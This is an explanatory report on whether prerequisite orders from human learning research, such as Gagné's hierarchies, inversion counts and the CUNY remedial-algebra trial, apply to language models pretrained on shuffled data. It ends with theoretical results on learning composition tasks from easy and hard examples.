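# Do prerequisite orders from human teaching apply to language models trained on mixed data?

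## The argument about mixed training data and the terms it needs

The argument about mixed training data challenges an assumption that people who study language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, often make: that models learn skills in the same order as school pupils. On this assumption, a model that can do algebra can surely add, and a model that cannot yet add must be a long way from algebra. Pupils usually learn to add years before they start algebra because their teachers present the two in that order. A language model gets them together. A single batch of its training text may contain a shop receipt, a page of sums for six-year-olds and a worked solution of a quadratic equation, and the training procedure adjusts the model on all of them at once.

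The answer matters to evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, because some of them rely on precursor tasks, which are easier tests that a model should pass before it can do the dangerous thing. If a model can acquire the dangerous skill first, its failure on the easier test could falsely reassure them.

### How pretraining mixes easy and hard text

Pretraining is the long first phase of a language model's training. Software splits the training text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. At every position in a text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is close to zero when that probability is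 close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss, and moves every parameter a little the other way. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss averaged over a batch of texts, and η for the size of the step.

This happens over and over, on a great deal of text. The openly documented Olmo 3 models processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens in their main training phase, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*. Engineers first cut the documents into samples. The pipeline in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses samples of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, so a mathematics textbook becomes a hundred pieces or more. Engineers normally shuffle the samples, which keeps the mixture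 of sources roughly constant throughout training. For example, if one sample in 200 contains some algebra, each batch of 1,000 samples, or about two million tokens, will include about five that do. In this report, "mixed data" means data shuffled in this way. A curriculum is a deliberate order of training material, usually from easy to hard, so the mixture changes as training goes on.

Developers shuffle training data for mathematical convenience. With random order, the gradient from each batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole corpus, and the standard proofs that training converges apply. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, objects that this reasoning established only that random order is sufficient for learning, not that it is the best order. Shuffling does not hold algebra back until the model has learned addition, so algebra samples can update the parameters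 from the first step, when the model cannot yet add two and three.

Real pretraining is not perfectly mixed, though. A sample from a textbook still runs from its easier paragraphs to its harder ones. Developers also often follow the main phase with a smaller phase of selected data, which is a coarse curriculum. For Olmo 3, this second phase was 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the main phase, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge.

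During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at particular moments. Researchers can load an early checkpoint months later and test it on addition, but they can't go back and test a pupil at an earlier age. Checkpoints therefore let researchers date when a model acquires a skill. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold.

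### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

In ordinary use, a prerequisite is a skill that someone must have before they can learn or perform another. This definition conflates three claims about an easier task A and a harder task B, called containment, facilitation and prediction below.

Containment means that B includes A as a step. In his undated film *Teaching Intellectual Skills*, the psychologist Robert Gagné gives the example of adding two-place numbers, which includes adding one-place numbers and carrying. Gagné arranged skills into learning hierarchies, in which mastering the lower skills is supposed to make the higher ones learnable. Researchers can also build containment into a test. Liu and colleagues chain simple component tasks into composite tasks, for instance by asking for the -ing form of a verb and then for capitals, so that "run" should become "RUNNING". They call this dependency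 design-level because it comes from how they built the task, and they don't claim that the model works through the same steps.

Facilitation means that learning A makes B easier to learn. *Predictive, scalable and interpretable knowledge tracing on structured domains* (2024), which concerns human learners, treats a prerequisite as a causal link of this sort. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which names human learning hierarchies as its inspiration, applies the idea to models and makes it measurable. Its definition compares n(B), the amount of data a model needs to reach a set loss on B when it trains on B alone, with n(A,B), the amount it needs when it draws evenly on data for A and for B. A is a prerequisite of B if n(A,B) ≤ n(B). This condition is demanding because about half of the mixture is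 data for A, and those examples must help the model learn B at least as much as the examples of B they replace. The definition does not require A to come first, so two skills that improve side by side can satisfy it.

Prediction is the claim that, in a population of learners, those who pass A are more likely to pass B. Knowledge space theory, a branch of mathematical psychology, has a strict version of this claim called the surmise relation. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026) states that under this relation, mastering B implies having mastered A, so a learner who has not mastered A cannot have mastered B. The relation does not require an explanation of why this is so.

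Each of the three can hold without the other two. Containment, for example, can hold even though a model might produce "RUNNING" directly, without first forming the lower-case word, because the capitalized form appears in headlines and on signs. Practice on lower-case forms then need not speed up learning of the capitals, and a test of one need not predict performance on the other. Human learners also have alternative routes. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) gives an example in which a student can reach item b by mastering d, or a and c, or c and e. Each route has requirements, but no single item is required by all of them.

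One skill can facilitate another without being part of it or predicting who has it. Knowing Latin makes Italian easier to learn, but speaking Italian involves no Latin step, and a Latin test given to adults in Rome would barely help predict who speaks Italian, because nearly all of them do. One skill can also predict another merely because of when the two are taught. If a school drills French verbs in one year and teaches trigonometry two years later, then in a test of the whole school, almost everyone who passes trigonometry will also pass French verbs, although neither subject contains the other or helps with it.

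### Counting inversions

Give 100 learners an easier task and a harder one, and suppose the results come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Pass the harder task | Fail the harder task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the easier task | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Fail the easier task | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Only one of the four cells counts against the claim that the harder task requires the easier one. *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences* (Phillips, 1977), a review of how education researchers check hierarchies, explains that learners who pass only the easier task do not contradict the claim, because instruction may not have taken them any further. There are 15 such learners here. The 5 who pass only the harder task are inversions, cases in which a learner passes the harder, composite task while failing, or before passing, one of its components. The inversion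 rate is the number of inversions divided by the number of learners who pass the harder task, which gives 5/65, or 7.7 per cent. Phillips calls the complement of this rate, here 60/65, the "consistency ratio".

The result depends heavily on the denominator. In the second row, 5 of the 25 learners who fail the easier task pass the harder one, so taking failure on the easier task as reassurance about the harder one would be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Another index that Phillips gives counts learners who fail both tasks as support for the hierarchy. It comes to 80/85, or 94 per cent, so the same table passes the 90 per cent threshold used for an acceptable hierarchy despite that 20 per cent error rate.

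Five inversions also do not refute dependence on their own. They would appear if all 65 who pass the harder task had mastered the easier one, but one in thirteen of them slipped on the easier test. *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement* (White and Clark, 1973) derives a statistical test of the hypothesis that everyone who has one skill also has another, allowing for error in the questions that measure them.

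A correlation between the tasks is limited evidence that one depends on the other, because it has no direction and can result from schooling alone. For pass-or-fail results like these, the usual coefficient is (60 × 20 − 15 × 5) / √(75 × 25 × 65 × 35), or about 0.54. That is substantial, but it stays the same if the labels "easier" and "harder" are swapped, while the number of inversions rises from 5 to 15. To see how schooling could produce this correlation, suppose that 19 of the 100 learners have had no lessons in either subject and fail both tasks. Of the other 81, 75 pass the easier task, and 60 of those (80 per cent) pass the harder one; 6 fail the easier task, and 5 of those (83 per cent) pass the harder one. Among learners who had lessons, then, results on the easier task are almost useless for predicting results on the harder one. The correlation comes from the difference between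 learners who had lessons and those who did not. The same problem arises with checkpoints, because most skills improve with more training, and any two that do will correlate across checkpoints whether or not one depends on the other.

The correlation can also be weak when there are no inversions. If 50 learners pass both tasks, 48 pass only the easier one and 2 pass neither, the correlation is only 0.14, because almost everyone passes the easier task.

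Checkpoints also let a researcher look for inversions in time, where the composite task has an earlier emergence time than one of its components. Whether an inversion is found can depend on the threshold. For example, a component task might reach 60 per cent accuracy at the third checkpoint and rise slowly to 85 per cent by the ninth, while the composite task reaches 55 per cent at the fifth and 90 per cent at the seventh. The component emerges first if the threshold is 50 per cent, but the composite does if it is 80 per cent.

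### The argument and the opposing thesis

The argument about mixed data has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Teaching order, scarce practice time and limited working memory all shape the order in which people acquire skills, so a human hierarchy partly reflects those constraints as well as the skills themselves.
2. Pretraining on mixed data lacks or changes all three.
3. So the fact that people learn A before B is weak evidence that a model will.

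Skill hierarchies drawn from human learners can easily reflect the order in which the skills were taught. *Prerequisite-driven Q-matrix Refinement for Learner Knowledge Assessment* (2022) attributes the prerequisite order among skills to the fact that people teach and learn them in sequence. This is an assumption of the paper's method rather than a finding, but other methods also rely on teaching order. *Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) infers prerequisites from the exercises learners take on online platforms, where an expert's curriculum usually sets the sequence. The method can't find the prerequisites when the exercises are given in random order, so the ones it finds in the usual case may partly reflect the expert's curriculum.

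Pupils have limited practice time, and a school that taught algebra before its pupils had mastered addition would waste much of it. LeDoux estimates that a frontier model trains on roughly a thousand times as much language as a child encounters in a decade. Even so, examples of a particular skill can be scarce. In Natural Instructions, a collection of written tasks for training models, Chen and colleagues found that Spanish makes up 5 per cent of the data and question generation 4 per cent, but question generation in Spanish only 0.2 per cent. A model may well be slow to learn a combined skill simply because it sees so few examples of it.

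Gagné held that a learner must have the subordinate skills in working memory when learning a new one. A pupil who still counts on her fingers to add seven and eight has little attention left for an equation. A gradient step does not have this bottleneck, because it adjusts all the parameters at once using a whole batch. Models have other limits, such as a fixed amount of computation per token, so "changes" is a safer word than "lacks" for this constraint.

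The argument shows only that the human order is a poor guide to the order in which models learn. It doesn't show that models have no order, or even that theirs differs from ours. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about curricula in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They argue that curricula appeal in machine learning largely because they work for people, whose learning mechanisms differ from a model's. The argument about mixed data affects the three meanings of prerequisite unequally. It weakens prediction most, because a teaching timetable alone can produce it, and leaves containment intact, because containment depends on the task and not the learner.

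The opposing thesis does without a teacher altogether:

1. A learner who works through a composite task step by step can do no better on the whole than on its weakest step.
2. Gradient training tends to fit simpler patterns before more complicated ones, even when both are in the data from the start.
3. So skills should emerge in a stable order, components before composites, whoever the learner is and however random the data.

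Simple arithmetic supports the claim about steps. If a model gets each of two steps right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the composite task right 49 per cent of the time. If a skill counts as emerged at 50 per cent accuracy, both components have emerged and the composite has not, although all three accuracies may have been rising since the first batch. The argument is weaker if the model can take a shortcut, because a model that produces "RUNNING" directly is not working through the steps.

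The second premise is called simplicity bias. One plausible mechanism is that a simple, common regularity lowers the loss on many samples at once, so their gradients agree and add up, while a rare and intricate one contributes little to the batch's total gradient. A pattern that is simple for a network may not be easy for a pupil. Liu and colleagues, who defend the thesis as the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, concede that notions of simplicity are often underspecified and do not provide a measure of how complex a task is.

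The two positions are partly compatible. Models could share a stable order, learning components before composites, that still differs from the classroom order, so a shared order among models would not show that they follow the human one. The two positions differ over pairs of skills that schools teach in sequence even though neither skill contains the other or is simpler. The number of such pairs depends on how much of the human hierarchy comes from the skills themselves and how much from the way schools schedule them.

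## Whether human prerequisites come from the skills or from the teaching

Since the 1960s, psychologists and education researchers have tried to separate the order in which skills depend on one another from the order in which schools teach them. Most of their work grew out of Gagné's learning hierarchies. It supports some real dependence between skills, at least in mathematics, but schooling alone could explain much of the evidence once offered for it.

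### How Gagné built a learning hierarchy

*Learning Hierarchies* (Gagné, 1968) traces the idea to an experiment with a self-teaching program on number series. The final task was to write a formula for the sum of a series, and some learners got much further than others. Gagné suspected that the slower learners were held back by a lack of particular skills that the program required but did not teach, rather than by lower intelligence. To find those skills, he asked what a person would already have to be able to do to learn the final task just by being told how. He then asked the same question about each answer, working down to nine subordinate skills.

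The nine skills included finding a number in a table from the letters that marked its row and column, and picking out the numbers that formed a certain pattern on the page. Gagné stressed that such skills have no logical connection with number series. Learners needed them because the program laid the series out in tables, and a program with a different layout would have had different prerequisites. So even in the founding example, part of the hierarchy came from the format of the teaching, though not from its timetable.

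Gagné checked the hierarchy on seven learners. He tested each one on the subordinate skills, taught whichever ones they lacked, and gave them spoken or written directions for the final task but no practice on it. Six of the seven then wrote correct formulas for series they had not seen before. This is a test of facilitation, because Gagné taught the missing lower skills and then tested the higher one. But two of the seven already had all the subordinate skills and needed only the directions, so only five learners could show whether teaching the missing skills helped.

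In a later study of adding positive and negative numbers, 73 per cent of learners who had acquired the skill just below the final task went on to achieve the task, against 9 per cent of those who had not. Gagné took this as evidence of positive transfer, meaning that the lower skill made the task easier to learn. It is better evidence that the lower skill predicts success on the task, because nobody decided at random who would acquire that skill, and a quick or attentive pupil is more likely to pick up both.

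Gagné claimed less for hierarchies than some of his followers did. He said that a hierarchy described only the most probable route for a group of learners, and that an individual could skip a subordinate skill or use an ability from a different field instead. He also came to think that hierarchies apply to skills and not to facts. One of his students had drawn up a hierarchy for predicting the weather from a chart, and fourth-graders who followed lessons based on it learned little. Gagné thought this was because the hierarchy listed what children should know instead of what they should be able to do.

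Gagné also distinguished the hierarchy of skills from the order of the lessons. Other researchers had found that adults learned equally well from a teaching program when its parts were scrambled, apparently because they rearranged the material in their heads. Gagné accepted this result and kept his hypothesis that lower skills would help with higher ones whatever the order of presentation. Training on mixed data therefore does not contradict his theory. A model could be trained on algebra and addition together from the first batch and still learn algebra faster because of what it had learned about addition.

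### Test results that fit almost any order

In 1973, Richard White published a severe critique of the older studies of learning hierarchies. According to Whelan (1982), in *A Study Investigating a Hierarchical Model Relating to Stoichiometric Calculations*, White objected that nearly all of them had too few learners, vaguely defined skills, a single question for each skill, or tests given only after the whole program was over. He concluded that they could not establish even one step of any hierarchy. A year later, White and Gagné (1974), in *Past and future research on learning hierarchies*, proposed that work on whether hierarchies are valid was virtually at an end, because recent studies had supported them.

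The standard index was also weak. This was the index, with its threshold of 0.90, that counts learners who fail both tasks as support for a hierarchy. Researchers applied it to each pair of neighbouring levels and called it the proportion of positive transfer:

P = (pass both + fail both) / (pass both + fail both + inversions)

Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, tried the index on an order they knew to be arbitrary. They used Gagné's method to break whole-number addition into 33 levels, one of which was adding two two-digit numbers with a carry. They wrote three sums for each level and counted two correct answers as a pass. One form of the test put the levels in logical order and another in random order, and 111 pupils in grades 3 to 6 completed each form. Of the 32 neighbouring pairs, 31 reached 0.90 in the logical order and 29 in the random order. The mean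 values of P were 0.97 and 0.96, which did not differ statistically significantly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 85 of 111 pupils pass both of two levels, 15 fail both, 8 pass only the easier one and 3 pass only the harder one. P is then 100/103, or 0.97. If the harder level is instead assumed to come first, the 8 pupils replace the 3 as the inversions, and P is 100/108, or 0.93, which still counts as confirmation. P stays high because the 100 pupils who pass both or fail both far outnumber the 11 whose results could show which level comes first. Phillips and Kane concluded that data from levels a pupil has already mastered, or has not begun to learn, should not be used.

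Their shuffle was only partial. To avoid giving weaker pupils the hardest sums first, they drew the first 16 levels at random from the lower half of the hierarchy and the other 17 from the upper half. A full shuffle would have put more very easy levels directly after very hard ones, and P might have fallen further. Still, the study weakens the case for any hierarchy that rests on this index and on test results alone. It concerns prediction, and it shows how schooling affects the data, because a sixth-grader who has been taught the whole arithmetic syllabus passes every level, whatever order a researcher lists them in. Results from a finished language model that passes all 33 levels would be just as uninformative about prerequisite order.

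White proposed two ways of doing better. The more thorough, described by Phillips, is to teach the skills in every possible order to different groups and see which group learns best. Three skills require six groups, but Gagné's nine would require 362,880. The more practical way is to teach a single sequence to at least 150 learners and ask two or more questions on each skill directly after its lesson. The researcher then deletes any link that too many learners contradict, using a test that allows for careless slips. Testing straight after each lesson leaves less time for outside schooling to obscure the pattern. But the method can only remove links that the researcher thought of, and every learner still follows the same teaching order.

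Whelan tried methods of this kind on stoichiometry, the part of chemistry that deals with the quantities of substances in a reaction. He drew up a hierarchy of nine skills and tested 237 Canadian school students soon after their teachers had covered the topic. The results did not support the hierarchy. They fitted a rearrangement of eight of the skills, but it put three of the simpler ones, including converting between mass and moles, in an order that made little sense. Whelan collected more data on those three and found that his original order was right. He also looked for facilitation by giving students a booklet on the skills they had missed and then retesting them. He found it among only three of the upper skills, but his test was inconclusive for some of the others.

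Testing children on skills they have not yet been taught can help separate the order in which skills develop from the order in which schools teach them. In a 1968 experiment that Whelan recounts, Raven gave 160 children aged five to eight tasks on momentum, speed and the conservation of matter. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, so a physics course would teach speed first. The results suggested that the children grasped momentum first and speed last, and this order does not seem to have come from lessons.

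But Raven's measurements were too weak to support that conclusion. Raven used only one task for most of the concepts, the children could not directly see the objects whose speed they had to compare, and the momentum tasks required only an intuitive grasp. Murray later tested 197 pupils with two questions for each skill and a more carefully drawn hierarchy, and the logical order held up with little change. Reports of inversions in language models could also come from weak measurements.

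### Teaching the same steps out of order

An experimenter can measure the effect of teaching order directly by teaching the same lessons in two different orders. Phillips reviews several such experiments, with mixed results. In four studies from 1969 to 1973, learners who followed a hierarchy did reliably better than those who got the same material scrambled. The studies compared time taken, errors made along the way and scores on a final test of complex problems. Brown, one of the experimenters, concluded that order matters for complex tasks even when the learners are bright and fairly mature. Four other studies, published between 1962 and 1967, found that order made little difference, though a later reviewer faulted the design of some of them.

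Miller's 1969 summary of the research on mathematics partly reconciles the two groups. Learners could master the individual subtasks from randomly ordered lessons, but a logical order was best for overall efficiency and effectiveness. On this reading, a scrambled order slows people down without making the higher skills unlearnable. There is also probably no single correct order. When Phillips and Kane taught mathematics in seven sequences, each derived by a different method of validating hierarchies, one sequence did significantly better than the other six, but none was best for achievement, retention, transfer and speed all at once.

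These experiments test facilitation, and they are the best evidence in this literature that a sequence helps people for reasons other than habit. They are weaker evidence about language models, because each pupil goes through a short scrambled course only once and may never again see an advanced step that came too early, whereas a model that gains nothing from an algebra sample in the first batch of pretraining will be trained on many more algebra samples.

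Teachers often extend the idea of a hierarchy from skills to facts, and hold that pupils must know the facts of a topic before they can reason about it. The cognitive scientist Pooja Agarwal tested this in *Retrieval Practice & Bloom's Taxonomy* (2019) through three experiments with college and middle-school students. The students studied some material and then practised with fact quizzes, with higher-order quizzes that asked them to apply or analyse what they had learned, or with a mixture. Fact quizzes improved later scores on facts but not on higher-order questions. Higher-order and mixed quizzes both improved scores on higher-order questions. These results again concern facilitation, and they fit Gagné's view that facts and skills follow different rules. All the students had studied the material before the quizzes began, so the experiments do not show that students can reason about a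 subject without knowing any facts.

### Why limited memory and scarce practice call for an order

People can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, about four by common estimates, and lose them within seconds unless they rehearse them. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, bases its teaching advice on that limit. Its key concept is element interactivity, which is how much a learner has to consider several items together because each one affects the others. Spanish vocabulary is low in element interactivity because a pupil can learn the word for "dog" without thinking about the word for "cat". A list of 500 words is therefore a lot of work, but pupils can learn it in almost any order.

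An equation is different. Take 3(x − 4) + 5 = 2x. The solution runs:

1. Multiply out the bracket: 3x − 12 + 5 = 2x.
2. Combine the plain numbers: 3x − 7 = 2x.
3. Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 7 = 0.
4. Add 7 to both sides: x = 7.

A beginner has to remember that the 3 multiplies the 4 as well as the x, that the minus sign stays with the 12, that −12 and 5 make −7, that she must make any change to both sides, and that the aim is to get x alone. She has to hold all of these in mind at once, because losing the minus sign in the first line changes what she has to do in the last. A practised pupil recalls "multiply out the bracket" from long-term memory as a single step, which takes up one place in working memory where the beginner needs three or four.

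The usual advice is therefore to teach brackets and negative numbers until they are automatic, and only then teach equations. Part of that order comes from the task, because the solution includes the sum −12 + 5 no matter who works it out. The rest comes from the limits of the learner's memory. If the beginner has a calculator for the sums and a sheet listing the four steps, she has less to keep in mind and may learn to solve the same equations before she is reliable with negative numbers.

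Cognitive load theory may also explain why the experiments on scrambled lessons disagree. If the theory is right, scrambling should do the most harm when the material has many interacting elements and the learner knows few methods for handling them. It should do little harm when the learner is an experienced adult or the material comes in separate pieces. Brown's conclusion about complex tasks fits this, as does the finding that adults coped with a scrambled program. But those studies weren't designed to test the theory, and they differ in too many other ways to strongly support it.

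Limited practice time also favours teaching the steps first. Suppose that an equation has five steps and a pupil gets each right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. She will solve 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of her equations correctly. If she first practises the steps until she gets each right 95 per cent of the time, she will solve 77 per cent. If she learns only from the equations she gets right, 100 exercises give her 8 to learn from without the preliminary practice and 77 with it. To reach 77 without it, she would need about 1,000 exercises, which no school has time for. A teacher with time for 100 should therefore drill the steps first, but a learner with an unlimited supply could start with whole equations and still learn to solve them.

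The assumption that a pupil learns only from her successes is harsh, and relaxing it further weakens the case for a sequence. A pupil who reads a worked solution can learn from every line, including those she would have got wrong. Pretraining is more like reading a worked solution than taking an exam. The loss applies to each token separately, so a model can improve on the last line before it is good at the first.

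### Students who skipped remedial algebra

One of the most influential experiments on a course prerequisite took place at three community colleges of the City University of New York (CUNY) in the autumn of 2013. American colleges often require new students who fail a mathematics placement test to pass a remedial course, which earns no credit, before they take any college mathematics. Alexandra Logue, a psychologist who had been CUNY's provost, and her colleagues Mari Watanabe-Rose and Daniel Douglas wanted to know whether the requirement did any good. They describe the trial in Education Next's *Reforming Remediation*. They recruited 907 students who needed remedial algebra by CUNY's rules and whose intended subjects did not require college algebra, and assigned them at random to one of three courses:

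- remedial elementary algebra
- the same algebra course with a two-hour workshop each week
- college-level statistics with a two-hour workshop each week

Twelve instructors each taught one class of every kind, so differences between teachers could not explain the results.

Two weeks into the term, 717 of the students were still enrolled in their assigned classes. Of these, 39 per cent passed algebra, 45 per cent passed algebra with workshops and 56 per cent passed statistics. The algebra group with workshops had lost more students by then than the other two groups, so it is safer to count everyone the researchers assigned. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, does this in *WWC Review of the Report "Should Students Assessed as Needing Remedial Mathematics..."*. Its adjusted pass rates for all 907 students are lower, at 31, 36 and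 48 per cent, but the order is the same. The Clearinghouse gave the trial its highest rating for design.

Algebra students took a common exam that CUNY marked by a fixed scheme, while each statistics instructor graded his or her own class, so the gap in pass rates doesn't show who learned more. The statistics pass rate matters more for the question of prerequisites. About half of the students who had failed an algebra test and had not taken remedial algebra passed statistics, which officially depended on algebra.

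This refutes the strict form of prediction, in which nobody passes the harder course without the easier one. A weaker form may survive, because algebra results do seem to predict statistics results somewhat. In the previous year, 69 per cent of the students who had not needed remediation passed statistics, 13 points more than in the trial. Students in the trial who had only just failed the placement test did almost as well, at 68 per cent. The comparison between the two years was not randomized, however.

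A course can look more necessary than it is when only the students who passed it are counted. In CUNY's older records, 68 per cent of students who took statistics after remedial algebra passed. That figure covers only students who had already passed algebra, which just 37 per cent did, so it may overstate how well algebra prepared students for statistics. Education Next calculates that even if everyone who passed algebra had gone straight on to statistics, only 0.37 × 0.68, or 25 per cent, of the original group would have passed it within two terms.

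The later results favoured the statistics group for several years. In *The long term impacts of corequisite mathematics remediation with statistics*, a seven-year follow-up, these students were 50 per cent more likely than the algebra group to complete a two-year degree within three years, and twice as likely to complete a bachelor's degree within five. They also earned $3,000 to $4,500 more a year in years five to seven. Completion rates were still modest, with only about a quarter of the statistics group holding the two-year degree after three years and 14 per cent holding the bachelor's degree. By the end of the seven years the algebra group had nearly caught up, according to Douglas, who led the analysis. The follow-up attributes the higher wages to earning the degree sooner. This is a good reason to drop the remedial course, but it shows how failing a requirement sets students back,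 not what they need to know to learn statistics.

The most serious objection is that the trial changed the subject as well as the requirement. Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report makes this point in *Inside the perplexing study that's inspired colleges to drop remedial math*. Logue had wanted to compare remedial algebra with college algebra, which would have been a direct test, but CUNY taught too many versions of college algebra. The trial therefore shows that students can learn introductory statistics without a remedial algebra course, but not that they can learn advanced algebra without elementary algebra, where the second is much more likely to depend on the first. Students in the statistics group were later just as likely as the others to complete courses on the track from algebra to calculus, but all of them had chosen subjects that did not require that track.

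The workshops are another difficulty. Advanced undergraduates or recent graduates led them, and students spent most of each session on the topics they found hard. If a statistics student got stuck on a square root, the workshop leader could explain square roots on the spot. She would still have learned the component skill, just without a separate course. The trial had no group that took statistics without workshops, so it can't rule this out. In algebra, workshops raised the pass rate by only five percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but help with gaps in a student's knowledge might matter more in statistics.

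Studies elsewhere differ on how much such support helps. Brookings' *New Kentucky research complicates the corequisite course consensus in higher education* describes research in Tennessee that found no detectable advantage for college courses with added support over the same courses without it. In college algebra, students who received the support were 16 percentage points less likely to pass than similar students who did not. A more recent Texas study reached a different conclusion.

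Lindsay Daugherty of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran a randomized trial in Texas that kept the subject the same, comparing remedial English with college English plus extra support. Students who went straight to the college course were more likely to earn credits in English, but they dropped out of college at the same rate as the others. Critics call this result weaker than CUNY's, and it is weaker on graduation rates. But both trials are evidence that the remedial course doesn't have to come first.

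Neither trial shows that statistics or English has no prerequisites. Most statistics courses teach standard scores early, for example. If the mean mark in a test is 70 and the standard deviation is 8, a mark of 64 has a standard score of (64 − 70)/8, or −0.75. To work this out and interpret it, a student needs to subtract, divide and understand a negative decimal, but not to factor quadratics such as x² − 5x + 6, which the remedial syllabus covers along with polynomials and exponents. The researchers also set a minimum score on the arithmetic part of the placement test, which excluded students who might have struggled with the subtraction.

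CUNY's requirement treated elementary algebra as one skill, but it comprises perhaps several dozen, and introductory statistics uses only a few of them. Containment can hold strictly for those few but hardly at all for elementary algebra as a whole. A student who knows all the algebra that statistics requires can fail a broad algebra test because of polynomials, then pass statistics and be counted in the data as an inversion.

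## What mathematical models say about learning easy and hard tasks together

The CUNY trial could not show which parts of algebra each student knew or where she had learned them. In a mathematical model, researchers can build a hard task out of easy ones, decide exactly which examples a learner sees, and prove or measure how much training it needs. They can therefore test whether a learner with no teacher, timetable or human memory still needs the easy material first. These models leave out most of what makes language complicated, so they can't show what happens in a real pretraining run.

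*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) has the results that bear most directly on mixed data. It proves that learning a certain task from its hardest examples alone takes an extremely large amount of data or computation. Learning the task becomes feasible if easier examples come first, and equally feasible if all the difficulties are mixed together from the start.

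### The k-fold composition task

Wang and colleagues begin with an example of a question that language models often face: if John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, on what day does John play? To answer, the reader must combine the two facts in the text with a third that it leaves out, that a quarterback plays football. The k-fold composition task reduces such questions to a chain of lookups that alternates between facts the network must learn and facts given in the input.

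Each lookup is a permutation, a rule that sends each of N items to one of the same N items and uses every item once. There are k hidden permutations, π₁ to πₖ, which stay the same throughout training and never appear in the input. Each example comes with k new random permutations, σ₁ to σₖ, and a starting item x. The correct answer is:

f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ( … σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) … ))

Here is a case with k = 2 and N = 3:

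| Permutation | Sends 1 to | Sends 2 to | Sends 3 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (hidden) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| σ₁ (given) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| π₂ (hidden) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| σ₂ (given) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

π₁ sends item 1 to 2, σ₁ sends 2 to 3, π₂ sends 3 to 1, and σ₂ sends 1 to 2, so the answer is 2.

A 1-fold question uses only one hidden permutation, π₁, followed by one given permutation, σ₁. With the same input, the answer is 3. Since σ₁ sends only item 2 to 3, π₁ must send 1 to 2, so the learner can work out one entry of π₁ from a single easy example.

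The learner can infer much less from the 2-fold example. Its answer is 2, and σ₂ sends only item 1 to 2, so π₂ must have produced a 1. But the learner doesn't know what went into π₂, because that depends on π₁, which could send 1 to any of the three items. If π₁ sends 1 to itself, then π₂ sends 1 to 1. If π₁ sends 1 to 2, then π₂ sends 3 to 1, and if π₁ sends 1 to 3, then π₂ sends 2 to 1. Here a learner could collect more examples and check all 36 combinations of hidden permutations, but with k = 16 and N = 5 there are about 10³³ combinations.

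### Why the hardest examples alone give no signal

Gradient training does not check whole combinations. It makes small changes that lower the loss, which works only if a partly correct solution has a lower loss than a wrong one. On this task it barely does. Suppose a learner has a guess for each hidden permutation, and its guess for πᵢ is right on mᵢ of the N items. A formula that Wang and colleagues derive can be rearranged to give the learner's accuracy on k-fold questions:

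accuracy = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × (m₁ − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (mₖ − 1)/(N − 1)

The term 1/N is the accuracy of pure chance, and the learner's knowledge affects accuracy only through the product. A randomly guessed permutation is right on one item on average, so its factor averages zero, and so does the whole product. A learner that knows 15 of 16 hidden permutations perfectly but guesses the last at random therefore does no better, on average, than a learner that knows none.

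The small example shows why. Suppose the learner knows π₁ and guesses that π₂ sends every item to itself, which is right only for item 2. Because σ₁ is random, the item that reaches π₂ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The learner gets the answer right a third of the time, the same as if it picked an item at random.

Getting a little better at every step hardly helps either. Suppose that N = 5, k = 16 and every guess is right on three items out of five. Each factor is then 1/2 and the product is 1/65,536, so accuracy rises from 20 per cent to about 20.001 per cent. A gain this small would equal the random variation in the measurement only with around a billion examples. On 1-fold questions, the same guesses would score 60 per cent.

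Wang and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for "statistical query" learners, which use the data only through approximate averages, such as the average gradient over many examples. To learn from k-fold examples alone, any such learner needs either a number of queries or a sample size that grows like N raised to a multiple of k. If N is 5 and k is 16, Nᵏ is about 153 billion, and each increase of one in k multiplies it by five. The theorem doesn't specify the multiple, so this figure is not a prediction for any particular network.

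The hard examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner with unlimited computing time could do so from a number of examples proportional to k times N, and that product is only 80 for k = 16 and N = 5. The obstacle is computational and comes from the task and from learning by small improvements. A learner can therefore need easy material even without the limits on working memory and school hours that shape human teaching.

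The theorem allows the errors in the averages to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the noise in gradient descent is random. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the connection between the theorem and actual training as heuristic.

### Learning from all difficulties at once

The learner in the two positive theorems is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention layers let each position in a sequence copy information from other positions. A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can solve the task exactly. The bottom layer stores the hidden permutations and computes 1-fold answers. The next layer joins two neighbouring 1-fold answers into a 2-fold answer, the one above joins two 2-fold answers into a 4-fold answer, and so on. A 16-fold answer therefore takes five layers.

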